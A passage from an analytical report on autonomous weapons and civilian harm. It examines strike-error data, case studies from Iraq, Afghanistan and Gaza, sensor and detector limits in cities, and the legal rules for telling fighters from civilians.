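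Even for these deaths, whether software could have helped depends on what the attacker got wrong. Software that reliably told a rifle from a walking stick might have protected some of the men drone pilots near Kherson took for soldiers, if the pilots wanted to know whether they were civilians. It would not have corrected a planner who had the wrong address, or who believed an informer's report that a house full of families was an ISIS headquarters.

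## Why strikes under human control hit the wrong people

How much a machine could improve on people depends on how common each kind of error is. Investigators can sometimes establish what the attackers in a strike saw and believed, and a few researchers have gathered enough investigations to estimate the share of each kind of error.

### Shares of error in the files and on the ground

The largest collection comes from the US military, whose officers assess reports that air strikes have harmed civilians. Using freedom-of-information law, *The New York Times* obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In 216 of them, officers judged it more likely than not that a strike had harmed civilians. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, sorted those cases by what went wrong.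 The newspaper's reporters also visited 60 of the sites, and at 35 they could find the exact point of impact and interview people who had been there.

| What went wrong | Military files: share of 216 cases | Military files: share of casualties | Site visits: share of 35 cases | Site visits: share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers took civilians for fighters | 4% | – | 17% | Nearly a third |
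| Attackers did not detect civilians | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| The strike set off fuel or stored explosives | – | Nearly a third | – | Half |
| Civilians entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half | 10% | – | – |

Casualties here are deaths and injuries. A dash marks a share the newspaper did not give. The shares for the site visits add up to more than 100 percent because one strike can go wrong in several ways.

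The military's figure of 4 percent for misidentification is almost certainly too low. A strike team that mistakes a farmer for a fighter records a dead fighter, and that record stays unless someone outside the military disputes it. Across all 1,311 assessments, officers interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice and visited a strike site only once. In January 2017, a strike planned well in advance hit three family homes in Mosul and killed 16 civilians, while ISIS buildings down the street were not hit. Officers reviewed 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon accepted it in 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper.

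According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon Review of Civilian Casualties Resulting from United States Operations*, a 2018 review for the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the procedure for identifying targets did not add to the risk for civilians, but two members of the study group, including Larry Lewis, called misidentification a main cause of harm. Khan reports that the two expected the military to undercount such errors because it had few troops on the ground.

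The files record people who walk or drive into the target area while a weapon is in flight much more reliably, because the camera is pointing at the target then. This helps explain why such incidents make up more than half of the cases but only a tenth of the casualties. In Foreign Policy's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), two RAND researchers explain that aircraft can often detect harm to a few people in the open but are poor at detecting it inside city buildings. The Pentagon therefore depends on outsiders, whose reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022).

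The site visits give a fuller picture of each strike, but the sample is small and includes only places where reporters found survivors or witnesses. Seventeen percent of the 35 cases is six strikes. The categories also overlap more than they appear to in the table. In July 2016, an American task force bombed three "staging areas" near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 ISIS fighters. Its investigators later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among them. Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers, who had gone to sleep in houses away from the front line. She discusses Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians, but if the villagers' account is right, the task force also mistook them for fighters.

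Lewis's higher estimate is that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, where soldiers often fired because they thought somebody was about to attack them. A CNA paper describes an observation post in Kunar province in May 2011, where soldiers had been attacked every day for a week. On the next ridge they saw people digging and moving rocks, none of them in a headscarf, and one with what looked like a weapon slung across the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their scarves. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all between 6 and 17 years old.

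Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two kinds. Attackers may misread a person's appearance or behavior, as in Kunar, or they may attach correct information to the wrong person or vehicle. For example, a surveillance crew might follow a fighter's car into traffic and end up following a different car. Better recognition of weapons would help in a case like Kunar, but it would not help the surveillance crew notice that the car had changed.

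Recognition would also do little to prevent questionable decisions on proportionality, a cause that the table omits. The law professor Oona Hathaway and Khan worked through the same files for *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) and calculate that at least a quarter of the casualties came from strikes in which that decision was questionable. In November 2016, for instance, a strike leveled a house to kill two fighters who had tried to enter the compound, and killed eight members of the family hiding inside, including a week-old baby.

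### The snipers in Jadida

In March 2017, a strike in Mosul's Jadida district killed at least 105 civilians even though the attackers had correctly identified their targets, two ISIS snipers firing at Iraqi troops from a roof. The attackers did not know about the people sheltering on the lower floors or about the explosives that, by the official account, brought the building down.

Pentagon investigators concluded that the officer who approved the strike could not have predicted that civilians were there. They also accused ISIS of deliberately drawing fire onto the building, a tactic for which they coined the term "CIVCAS (civilian casualty) entrapment". But Iraqi authorities had told Mosul's families to stay at home, so the attackers had reason to expect people in any building still standing.

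Even a weapon that followed Wood's rule of waiting until somebody opened fire would have been allowed to strike. A small armed drone that shot the snipers one at a time would probably have left the building standing, whether a pilot or a computer chose when to fire.

### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone crew followed a car that they believed belonged to an ISIS bomber. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who was running errands for the American aid charity he worked for. The people watching noticed that he stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and that he "gingerly" loaded the car with what was in fact water. When he reached home, somebody opened and shut a gate for the car, and the observers took this as another sign of a plot. The crew fired, killing Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

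Nearly every observation was accurate, but the conclusion was wrong. The attackers expected a bomber and interpreted ordinary acts to fit that expectation. They also lacked a clear view of the courtyard. In the military's investigation file, quoted by Airwars (2023), officials note that trees and an overhang limited the camera's angles, and the RAND researchers add that children were outside the frame. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video played a role (Marguiles 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). After the missile hit, a large second explosion seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb, but officials later thought a gas tank was the more likely source.

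Lewis and Ilachinski asked whether artificial intelligence could have helped, though they wrote before the military's file became public. The alert they propose for people entering the target area could not have flagged children the camera never showed. They also suggest an automatic pause in the attack, and software that maps places of civilian activity as carefully as analysts map suspected enemy sites. The map might have helped more, because Ahmadi's car had stopped that day at the office of his charity, which was registered with the American government's aid agency. That stop was evidence that he was not a bomber, and nobody was looking for such evidence.

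An autonomous weapon programmed to find cars that behave like a bomber's would have needed a target profile. That profile would presumably have included the signs that misled the crew, such as visits to suspected addresses and careful loading, so Ahmadi's car could well have matched it.

### The hostages in Gaza City

On 15 December 2023, three Israeli hostages who were no longer with their captors walked out of a building in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City. Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz had taken off their shirts, and one carried a stick with a white cloth on it. According to the Israeli army's inquiry, a soldier took them for a threat and opened fire. Two died at once. The third ran back inside and called for help in Hebrew. The battalion commander ordered the troops to stop shooting and told the man to come out, but two soldiers had not heard the order over the noise of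 a tank, and they killed him.

The army already had clues. Days earlier, soldiers in the area had heard calls for help in Hebrew and thought Hamas was trying to trick them. A drone had filmed signs on a nearby building asking for help for three hostages, and the army suspected a trap there too.

A machine might have helped most in this case. The men had bare chests, no weapons and a white cloth, all of which a camera can detect at short range. A weapon programmed to fire only at people using weapons would have spared them, and it would not have been frightened. But the soldiers fired because they expected a ruse, not because they failed to see the men clearly, and a commander who shared that expectation could have set a machine to strike any man who approached. That machine would have killed all three unless it could also understand the shout in Hebrew that made the battalion commander stop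 the shooting.

### The aid convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone crew struck three cars carrying staff of the food charity World Central Kitchen, killing seven aid workers. The army's inquiry reported that the crew had earlier seen a gunman on one of the trucks in the charity's convoy and concluded that Hamas fighters were traveling with it. When the cars left a warehouse without the trucks, an operator thought a passenger was carrying a rifle, though it was probably a bag. The crew hit the cars one after another within a few minutes.

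The charity had cleared its route with the army, but the details did not reach the people who ordered the strikes. The drone's camera could not make out the charity's logo on the car roofs in the dark. An Australian government review later found that armed local guards had accompanied the convoy, so the crew may have correctly identified a gun on the truck but misidentified the man holding it.

Software with no authority to fire could have prevented these deaths by checking every proposed target against a list of cleared aid movements, provided that somebody kept the list current. An image classifier might have told the bag from a rifle, but it would have worked from the same night-time picture and could not have read the logo any better than the crew did. The army said that the strikes on the second and third cars broke its own rules. After the first missile, a weapon that required fresh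 evidence for each car might have stopped, but one that treated the convoy as a single target would have continued as the crew did.

### Errors a machine would avoid, repeat or add

Software could most plausibly prevent the errors in which the video already showed the civilians. In November 2015, American analysts watched a man in Ramadi drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and the strike that followed killed a child. When reviewers played the same grainy video on a 62-inch screen, they saw that the object was a small person. In January 2017, a strike in east Mosul only partly collapsed a building, and the video showed eight unarmed people moving in the rubble, some apparently children. The crew did not report them, and the aircraft struck again. Khan found many cases in which civilians were visible but analysts missed them or failed to mention them to the attackers. Software that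 counts people and flags anyone of a child's height would help in such cases, though it might also miss a child whom trained analysts had mistaken for an object.

Machines could also pass on information more faithfully. In February 2010, a drone crew followed three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the crew there were children in the vehicles, but according to CNA, the American troops on the ground never heard this. The troops called in helicopters, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

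A machine would repeat any error its users put in its instructions. If they had sent it to the family homes in Mosul that were mistaken for an ISIS headquarters, it would have hit the coordinates accurately and still struck the wrong people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* points out that the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 should have involved little uncertainty, since the intended target was known and did not move. Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes planned long ahead as in hurried ones, so advance planning offers less protection than one would expect.

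Stale intelligence also leads to strikes on the wrong people. In March 2017, the coalition bombed two supposed ISIS headquarters in the Syrian town of Tabqa. Hathaway and Khan found that the only evidence on one of them was a report, almost six months old, that an ISIS official had frequented it. The coalition also bombed a supposed weapons factory that had been a bakery, using intelligence files 10 and 28 months old. A sensor on the weapon would not have corrected those files unless its makers had designed it to look for signs that the files were wrong.

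Autonomy could also add errors. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in the bright clothes that Afghan women often wear, though nobody had told them to look for this. A weapon whose profile described only the vehicles would have kept firing. Machines also make mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the software of a Patriot air-defense battery classified an American fighter jet as a ballistic missile. An operator put the system into its firing mode without checking the track, and seconds later it launched and killed the pilot. Every copy of the software could have the same fault, so one misleading pattern might cause the same wrongful strike all over a city, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

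### How many more strikes would cancel the gain

A lower error rate saves lives overall only if the number of strikes does not rise too much. Suppose, as an illustration, that a force's strikes kill 100 civilians, 40 of them through misidentification. A machine that halves misidentification would reduce the deaths to 80 for the same number of strikes. If the force then carried out 25 percent more strikes, the total would return to 100.

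In general, if misidentification causes a share *m* of the harm and the machine removes a fraction *r* of it, harm per strike falls by *m* × *r*. The increase in strikes that cancels the gain is *mr* / (1 − *mr*). The shares found in the collections give very different answers:

| Share of harm from misidentification | Basis | Fall in harm if a machine halves it | Extra strikes that cancel the fall | Extra strikes that cancel it if the machine removes all misidentification |
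|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Military files, by case | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 17% | Site visits, by case | 8.5% | 9% | 20% |
| One third | Site visits, by casualties | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | Illustration | 20% | 25% | 67% |
| Half | Afghanistan, by casualties | 25% | 33% | 100% |

The rows based on cases treat every harmful strike as equally deadly, but at the sites visited, misidentification accounted for 17 percent of the cases and nearly a third of the casualties. The one-third row is therefore the better guide to an air campaign over cities, though it rests on about six strikes. The table also assumes that the additional strikes are as dangerous as the old ones and that the machine makes nothing else worse. The second assumption matters a great deal because nearly three-quarters of the casualties at the sites came from strikes in which attackers had failed to detect civilians. If an autonomous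 weapon were a fifth worse at detecting civilians, and harm from that cause rose in proportion, total harm would rise by about 15 percent. Leaving aside the overlap between the two causes, that would cancel nearly all of the 17 percent reduction in harm from halving misidentification.

A force with better weapons may strike more often. Lewis told Khan that the American military had used its precision weapons to make "attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", including in city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot for each attack and exposes no soldier, so it removes two of the limits on how often a force can strike. The extra strikes might still reduce harm if they replaced something worse, such as 500-pound bombs or unguided rockets. Lewis proposed comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake, but that comparison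 would not reveal an increase in the total, because a force that struck more often could lower its rate of mistakes and still kill more civilians.

Armed forces can also reduce civilian harm by 20 percent without new weapons. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan tracked civilian casualties, studied their causes and changed its rules on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, whose CNA paper reports no apparent loss of mission effectiveness or increase in the force's own casualties.

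## What sensors can see in a dense city

At the strike sites in Iraq and Syria that *The New York Times* visited, nearly three-quarters of the casualties came from strikes in which the attackers had not detected civilians. A machine could do better only if its sensors detected those civilians. An autonomous weapon uses software called a classifier to sort its sensor readings into categories such as "person" or "vehicle", but the classifier cannot identify someone whom a wall, a dust cloud or a coarse image has kept out of those readings.

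### Lines of sight between buildings

Suppose a drone is searching a street 15 meters wide, and a 30-meter building stands between the drone and the street. The line from the far curb to the edge of the roof rises 30 meters over 15, an angle of about 63 degrees. From any lower angle on that side, the building hides the entire street surface. A drone flying at 100 meters would have to come within 50 meters of the far curb, measured along the ground, to see it.

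These dimensions are ordinary. ALSSA (2022), which writes manuals for all the American armed services, gives street widths of 7 to 15 meters in old quarters and 15 to 25 meters in newer planned districts. It allows about 4 meters per floor, so the 30-meter building has seven or eight floors. The drone would need an angle of 77 degrees on a 7-meter street and 50 degrees on a 25-meter street.

The drone can also look along the street instead of across it, but at a low angle, buses, stalls and other pedestrians hide the people behind them. Canopies like those ISIS hung over the streets of Raqqa also block the view from steep angles.

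A steep view also shows little of a building's interior. A camera looking down at 63 degrees through a window whose top is 2.2 meters above the floor sees only the first 1.1 meters of the room. A drone placed to see the woman carrying water might therefore see the gunner's muzzle and none of the people behind the gunner. It could see farther in by hovering opposite the window, but the gunner could easily shoot it down there.

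Careful flight planning can reduce these blind areas over time. In *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment*, Hague and Wolek (2025) simulated a drone searching for one moving car. For each point on the road network, their software calculated the airspace from which a camera would have a clear view, then steered the drone to where it was most likely to see the car. This worked better than simpler search patterns in cluttered surroundings when the sensor often gave false alarms. But the simulated drone stayed above the tallest building and searched only the roads, so the method does not help find people indoors.

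### What each sensor measures

Ordinary cameras record reflected light and usually provide the most detail. Walls and thick smoke or dust block their view completely. They can see through glass, but by day a window's reflection of the bright street may hide the darker room behind it. ALSSA warns that the shadows of buildings can hide people and vehicles, and that city lights can overwhelm night-vision equipment, which amplifies faint light.

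Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. A person stands out, even at night, if they are warmer or cooler than the background. Sun-heated walls, engines and fires reduce that contrast, and around sunrise and sunset neighboring objects can reach the same temperature and become hard to tell apart. Thermal cameras often work better than ordinary ones in thin smoke, but window glass is nearly opaque to the wavelengths most of them use. They would therefore show a gunner firing from an open window but not a family behind the closed window next door.

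Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, so it works in darkness, smoke and dust. Some radars detect moving objects by the change in frequency that movement causes. ALSSA recommends these when there is little traffic, such as after a curfew, because a single vehicle is hard to track on busy roads. Tall buildings also block the beam. Most radar images are too coarse to show whether a person is carrying a rifle or a pipe. Low-frequency radar can detect movement behind a light partition, but reinforced concrete weakens the signal badly and metal stops it.

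Radio waves may also help find hidden weapons. *Concealed Handgun Detection using WiFi Signals* (2026) describes software that learns from recordings of several people moving at once how a handgun under clothing disturbs Wi-Fi signals. The technique needs a transmitter and a receiver already in place, so it suits a building entrance better than a drone passing over a street.

Laser ranging, or lidar, times reflected pulses of light to build a three-dimensional map of nearby surfaces. It captures shape well and works in the dark, but it doesn't measure heat. Smoke and dust reflect some of the pulses, and glass may let a pulse through or bounce it elsewhere. ALSSA warns that glass can also reflect the lasers that mark targets for missiles, and that a missile may follow the reflection to the wrong place.

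Radio receivers pick up transmissions from phones, walkie-talkies and military radars, and estimate where they come from. They work well for the Harpy, because few civilian devices send signals like those of an air-defense radar. Phone signals are much harder to interpret. Thousands of phones may be active in a few city blocks, and their signals bounce off walls, which makes them hard to locate. Even a good fix often doesn't include the floor, and it doesn't show who is holding the phone. Receivers also can't detect a fighter's phone once it is switched off.

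Combining sensors helps because they fail in different conditions. Radar can follow a vehicle through dust that blocks a camera's view, and the camera can show what kind of vehicle it is once the dust settles.

### Basements, tunnels and upper floors

No combination of airborne sensors can reliably see through several concrete floors. People sheltering in a basement do not appear in any image, as happened before the strike in Mosul's Jadida district. ALSSA warns that buildings hide how many people are inside, and advises planners to study residents' daily routines. Analysts can then estimate how many people live in a block from how many come and go. The estimate is least reliable during a battle, when families stay inside for days.

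Tunnels present the same difficulty. Soldiers on the ground can find the entrances for aircraft to watch, but nobody watching an entrance can see who is already below.

Targets on upper floors are easier to see but harder to locate precisely. ALSSA notes that aircrews may struggle to determine a target's height among tall structures. A weapon aimed at the right map position but the wrong height could hit neighbors instead of the target.

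### How much detail reaches the software

The width one pixel covers at the target equals the distance times the pixel's width on the camera's sensor, divided by the lens's focal length. With 3-micrometer pixels and a 10-millimeter lens, each pixel covers 3 centimeters at 100 meters. A rifle barrel, about 2 centimeters thick, spans roughly one pixel, so the software may have little more than a faint line to work with.

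A longer lens gives more detail but covers less ground. With a 50-millimeter lens, a pixel covers 0.6 centimeters at the same distance. But an image 4,000 pixels wide would show 24 meters of the street instead of 120, and the woman with the water might be outside it.

Engineers often estimate how much detail is enough with the Johnson criteria, which the US Army scientist John Johnson published in 1958. Johnson measured how finely an imaging system had to resolve an object before trained observers had an even chance of succeeding at a task. To detect an object is to notice that something is there, to recognize it is to tell its class, such as a person or a truck, and to identify it is to tell the type within that class. Johnson counted pairs of dark and light lines across the object's narrower dimension. Detection took about one pair, recognition four and identification a little over six.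 Since a pair needs at least two pixels, the example camera has these limits:

| Task | Pixels across the object | Greatest distance for a person 50 cm wide | Greatest distance for the body of a rifle, 6 cm deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 830 m | 100 m |
| Recognition | 8 | 210 m | 25 m |
| Identification | 13 | 130 m | 16 m |

Between about 25 and 210 meters, this camera can show that someone is a person but not whether the object they are holding is a rifle. These are rough figures for human observers with an unobstructed view and good contrast, and software may do better or worse. They also correspond to only a 50 percent chance of success, which is far too low for a decision to fire.

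*HEROIC* (Chauhan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone and a ground robot searching together, and used 64,000 detections to test the software that separated real objects from false alarms. The software did no better than chance on objects less than 20 pixels tall and became reliable at about 30 pixels. With the study's low-resolution camera, a standing person was 30 pixels tall at 13.8 meters. That distance fell to 7.6 meters when rubble left 55 percent of the person visible, and to 4.2 meters at 30 percent.

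The sharper camera in the earlier example would extend those distances about fourteenfold, to roughly 190, 100 and 57 meters, but a steep viewing angle reduces the gain. From 63 degrees above the horizontal, a standing adult appears only about a meter long, mostly head and shoulders. At 100 meters, that length covers about 33 pixels instead of 57, barely above the threshold even with no rubble or parked car in the way.

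### Satellite navigation and radio links

A weapon also has to determine its own position. A satellite navigation receiver does this by timing signals from at least four satellites. Between tall buildings it may have a clear line to fewer than four, and some signals reach it only after bouncing off a wall, which makes the satellite seem farther away than it is. An error of ten meters might not matter in open country, but on a 7-meter street it could put the aim point in the building across the road. The signals are also very weak at ground level, so an enemy can jam or imitate them, and ALSSA warns that either can cause large targeting errors. A drone can instead navigate by comparing camera images with a stored map, but this is harder once fighting has changed the landmarks.

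Buildings also block the radio link that carries video to an operator and commands back to the drone. The link is most likely to fail when the drone drops below the rooftops, often just as the operator needs to check the target. Jamming can cut the link anywhere. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can finish an attack without a link. But without one, the operator can't see a child in the doorway and call off the attack.

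Losing the link also cuts the drone off from better computers. A detector is software that marks people or objects in images. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, used images from mountain search exercises to test a detector small enough to run on a search drone. It found 45 percent of the people on its own, and 54 percent when it sent the 16 image fragments most likely to show people in each frame to a larger model on the ground. The fragments took up only about 154 kilobytes, but a drone under heavy jamming might be unable to send even that.

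### How well detectors perform outside clear daylight

Detectors do well on clear images from places like those in their training data. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on two collections of aerial search-and-rescue images with simulated smoke, dust, rain, blur and darkness added. They used clear images to set each detector's threshold for reporting a person, then kept it fixed, as an operator in the field would have to. The table gives the share of people that the three detectors found under the most severe version of each condition.

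| Condition | Pictures from high altitude | Pictures from lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The test itself may have caused the gap between the two collections in rain and blur, because the researchers scaled the streaks and smears to the size of the image. This made them much longer relative to the people in the larger, high-altitude pictures. The "low light" condition was a dim dusk, not full night.

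Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one detector on 300 real drone pictures of cities at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. Darkness may not be the only cause, because the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes, not streets. Additional training on artificially darkened pictures raised the number of people found to 4. The researchers used publicly available detectors and trained them on one consumer graphics card. Military systems with thermal cameras should do much better at night.

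The detectors mostly failed by missing people and seldom marked the wrong spot. An operator or a weapon would therefore receive the same empty result from a deserted street as from a crowded one too dark for the detector to find anyone. If a weapon is supposed to hold fire when it detects bystanders, that result would permit the strike. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring the light during flight and not relying on a detector in conditions where it finds almost nobody. An autonomous weapon could follow a similar rule, but it would then be unavailable for much of the fighting in a smoky city.

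Detectors perform worse in unfamiliar places, even in good light. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold at one location to allow a fixed rate of false alarms. At new locations, the rate was 1.7 to 3.4 times as high. In their own footage from 117 meters, the detector ranked a walking person among its 16 most likely candidates in up to 92 percent of frames. For a person standing or lying still in earth-colored clothes, the share was 0 to 7.5 percent in clips from their own flights. In a city, people who keep still include snipers, the wounded and civilians hiding from the shooting.

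The researchers Manzini and Murphy tried using a detector in a real search for a missing hiker. It had found 84 percent of the people in a standard collection of test images, but it produced no useful lead from 18,759 frames from the search. It missed members of the search team and labeled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

Vehicles are easier to find than people, but detectors still do much worse on images unlike their training data. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports tests on thermal images of military and civilian vehicles. A standard detector scored 99.4 percent on images similar to its training data and 27.1 percent on images with different backgrounds and distances. The score combines how many vehicles the detector finds with how often it is right. An improved version scored 37.7 percent on the unfamiliar images, with 62 percent for a T-72 tank and 16 percent for a pickup truck. In cities,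 both fighters and civilians are much more likely to drive pickups than tanks.

*Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) finds that the accuracy of traffic-camera detectors "drops sharply" in a city they were not trained on, where the roads, viewpoints and mix of vehicles differ. Aerial detectors probably face a similar problem. VisDrone, one of the best-known collections of drone images, covers 14 cities from heights of 30 to 100 meters, according to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Its images were taken in peacetime and lack the rubble, smoke and burned-out vehicles of a battle. An army could retrain its software on images of the district it means to attack, but the fighting would keep changing the district.

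Researchers have published much less on spotting weapons from the air than on spotting people. The sizes in the Johnson table suggest that weapons would be harder to spot, since a rifle is much smaller than the person holding it. The person's body also often hides part of the rifle.

### Deception

An enemy can also deceive sensors. Armies have long used decoys, disguised military vehicles as civilian ones and altered the heat that equipment gives off, and ALSSA tells American aircrews to expect all of this in cities. The ICRC also warns of hacking and false signals, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, when nobody is trying to defeat them.

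Soldiers fall for decoys too, but they may grow suspicious when something looks out of place. A weapon with a fixed target profile would strike any decoy that matched it. Civilians suffer much of the harm. A decoy in an inhabited building draws fire onto the people living around it, and an army that learns the enemy is using commercial trucks may loosen its target profile until ordinary trucks match it.

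### Going close and waiting

A small robot could reduce most of these limits by looking from closer than 100 meters. At 10 meters, each pixel of the example camera covers 3 millimeters, and a rifle barrel spans about seven pixels. The robot can fly along the street below the rooftops or enter the building. It can also wait, as Arkin proposed, for the smoke to thin or for a person to turn around.

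Some of the necessary technology has existed for years. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began testing small quadcopters in cluttered surroundings under its Fast Lightweight Autonomy program, which aimed to have them fly themselves through buildings at up to 20 meters per second using only onboard cameras and sensors (DARPA, 2017). DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) reported a second round of flights in simulated urban environments without human assistance. Another program, OFFSET, aimed to support small infantry units with swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. Researchers rehearsed an urban raid with swarms in the third field experiment (*OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid*, DARPA, 2020) and held the sixth and last at an army training site in Tennessee in 2021 (*OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, DARPA).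 These programs tested whether robots could move and coordinate in a city, which is only part of what a weapon would need to find the right target.

DARPA's URSA program (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy) dealt more directly with distinction. It aimed to help American ground troops pick out threats among civilians, which otherwise required foot patrols. Kitware, a contractor, says that three teams took part in the first phase and that only its own went on to the second. Neither account gives an error rate, so the program's existence is not evidence that a machine can do the job.

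In simulations by Chauhan and colleagues, a drone guided a ground robot to a person in need of rescue when the drone's camera could not resolve the person from a safe height. The pair reached the person within 15 minutes in 84 percent of missions, compared with 35 to 54 percent for other search methods. The person was not moving away or shooting at the drone or robot.

The main drawback of searching up close is that it is slow. If a robot needed two minutes for each flat, it would take nearly an hour to search a seven-story block with four flats on each floor, and people could move between floors behind it. More robots would be faster, but each needs a battery and a way through closed doors, and many would lose their radio links inside. Troops under fire may not be willing to wait, as the Syrian militia's requests for air strikes in Raqqa showed. Going close also gives the enemy time to shoot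 at the robot or prepare a trap.

When attackers can wait, a robot in the stairwell of a building like the one in Jadida might find the families sheltering below the snipers. On the gunner's street, a robot hovering beside the man on the balcony could get a perfect image of him and his phone without establishing whether he was a lawful target.

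## Telling fighters from civilians when both are in view

Suppose a sensor gets past the smoke and the walls and delivers a sharp image of everyone on the street. The image settles whom an attacker may strike only if the facts that decide a person's status have an outward sign. Firing a machine gun has one, but membership of an armed group, the content of a phone call and the cargo under a tarpaulin usually do not. An attacker in a city is likely to meet all of these cases:

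| In view | Facts that decide whether it is a lawful target | What a clear image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian with a rifle | Whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities | The rifle and how they are using it, but not always against whom or why |
| Police officer or shop guard with a gun | Whether the state has made the police force part of its army; if not, whether the person is taking a direct part | A uniform and a gun |
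| Lookout with a phone | Whether the call forms part of a specific attack | Someone talking and watching troops |
| Fighter out of uniform, at home | Whether they belong to an armed group, and what they do in it | Someone in ordinary clothes |
| Wounded or surrendering soldier | Whether they can still defend themselves or have clearly expressed an intention to surrender | Often enough to decide, if the viewer understands the gesture |
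| Army medic | Whether the army has assigned them only to medical work, and whether they are keeping to it | An emblem, if they wear one and it is genuine |
| Civilian truck | Whether the enemy is using it now | The truck, and its load if nothing covers it |
| Block of flats with a firing position | Whether fighters are still using it, and what its destruction would achieve | A muzzle flash, but not whether the gunner has since left |

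### Where appearance misleads

A person in uniform with a gun is not always a lawful target. Military medics and chaplains wear uniforms but are protected from attack, and medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A target profile based on combat dress and a rifle would match an armed medic unless it also excluded people wearing the medical emblem.

Recognition software can only partly distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* lists what a soldier or a machine must recognize to spare a civilian truck parked near enemy forces: that the object is a vehicle, that the vehicle is a truck, that the truck is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. Better software helps with the first three steps, but the last depends on seeing the load. Even that may not be enough in Ukraine. *Bombs, Bots,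 and the Principle of Distinction* notes that both armies there have used civilian vehicles to move supplies, carry assault troops and evacuate the wounded, so soldiers climbing into a van could be setting out to do any of these.

For the man on the balcony, the legal test is whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, explain the version in the guidance that the lawyer Nils Melzer wrote for the ICRC in 2009. It has three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

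- It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- It must cause that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does.
- It must be designed to support one party to the conflict against another.

Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities does not depend on how much the act matters to the attack. A civilian who keeps watch during an ambush takes a direct part, even if the ambush would have succeeded without a lookout. Smuggling components for a roadside bomb is not direct participation, even if nobody could have built the bomb without them, but planting the bomb is. Someone filmed carrying a heavy bag toward a road could be smuggling components, planting a bomb or bringing home shopping.

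The man on the balcony may meet all three conditions or none, depending on what he is saying and to whom. An intercepted call could answer the question if the attacker could understand it and trace the voice to that balcony.

### How long a fighter remains a target

Sensors cannot settle whether a fighter eating dinner at home in jeans is a lawful target, because lawyers disagree about the rule. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection only "for such time" as they do so. The ICRC's guidance counts preparations for a specific attack, the journey there and the journey back as part of that time. Under this reading, someone who plants a bomb on Monday night is a lawful target until they get home, regains protection on Tuesday, and loses it again on setting out with another bomb on Wednesday. Critics call this repeated loss and return of protection a "revolving door."

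The guidance makes an exception for members of armed groups whose lasting role is to fight (a "continuous combat function"). Attackers may strike them anywhere and at any time, just as they may strike a regular soldier on leave in civilian clothes. The group's cook or accountant stays protected unless they join in the fighting. Wood accepts the exception but keeps the rule of holding fire when a person's membership is in doubt.

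The United States rejects the "revolving door", under which civilians regain protection each time they stop fighting, and treats members of hostile armed groups as targets whatever their role in the group. Israel's Supreme Court took an intermediate position in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It held that a person who joins an armed organization and commits a chain of hostile acts, with short rests in between, loses protection for the whole period, while someone who takes part only once or occasionally regains it afterward.

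The rule for who counts as a fighter affects what a weapon must detect. The narrower reading relies more on conduct, which a camera can sometimes record. The broader readings make more people lawful targets based on their membership in an armed group or their past acts, neither of which is visible while a man eats dinner. Face recognition might identify him, but the belief that he is a fighter would still come from a list compiled earlier, including any mistakes in it.

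### Surrender and wounds

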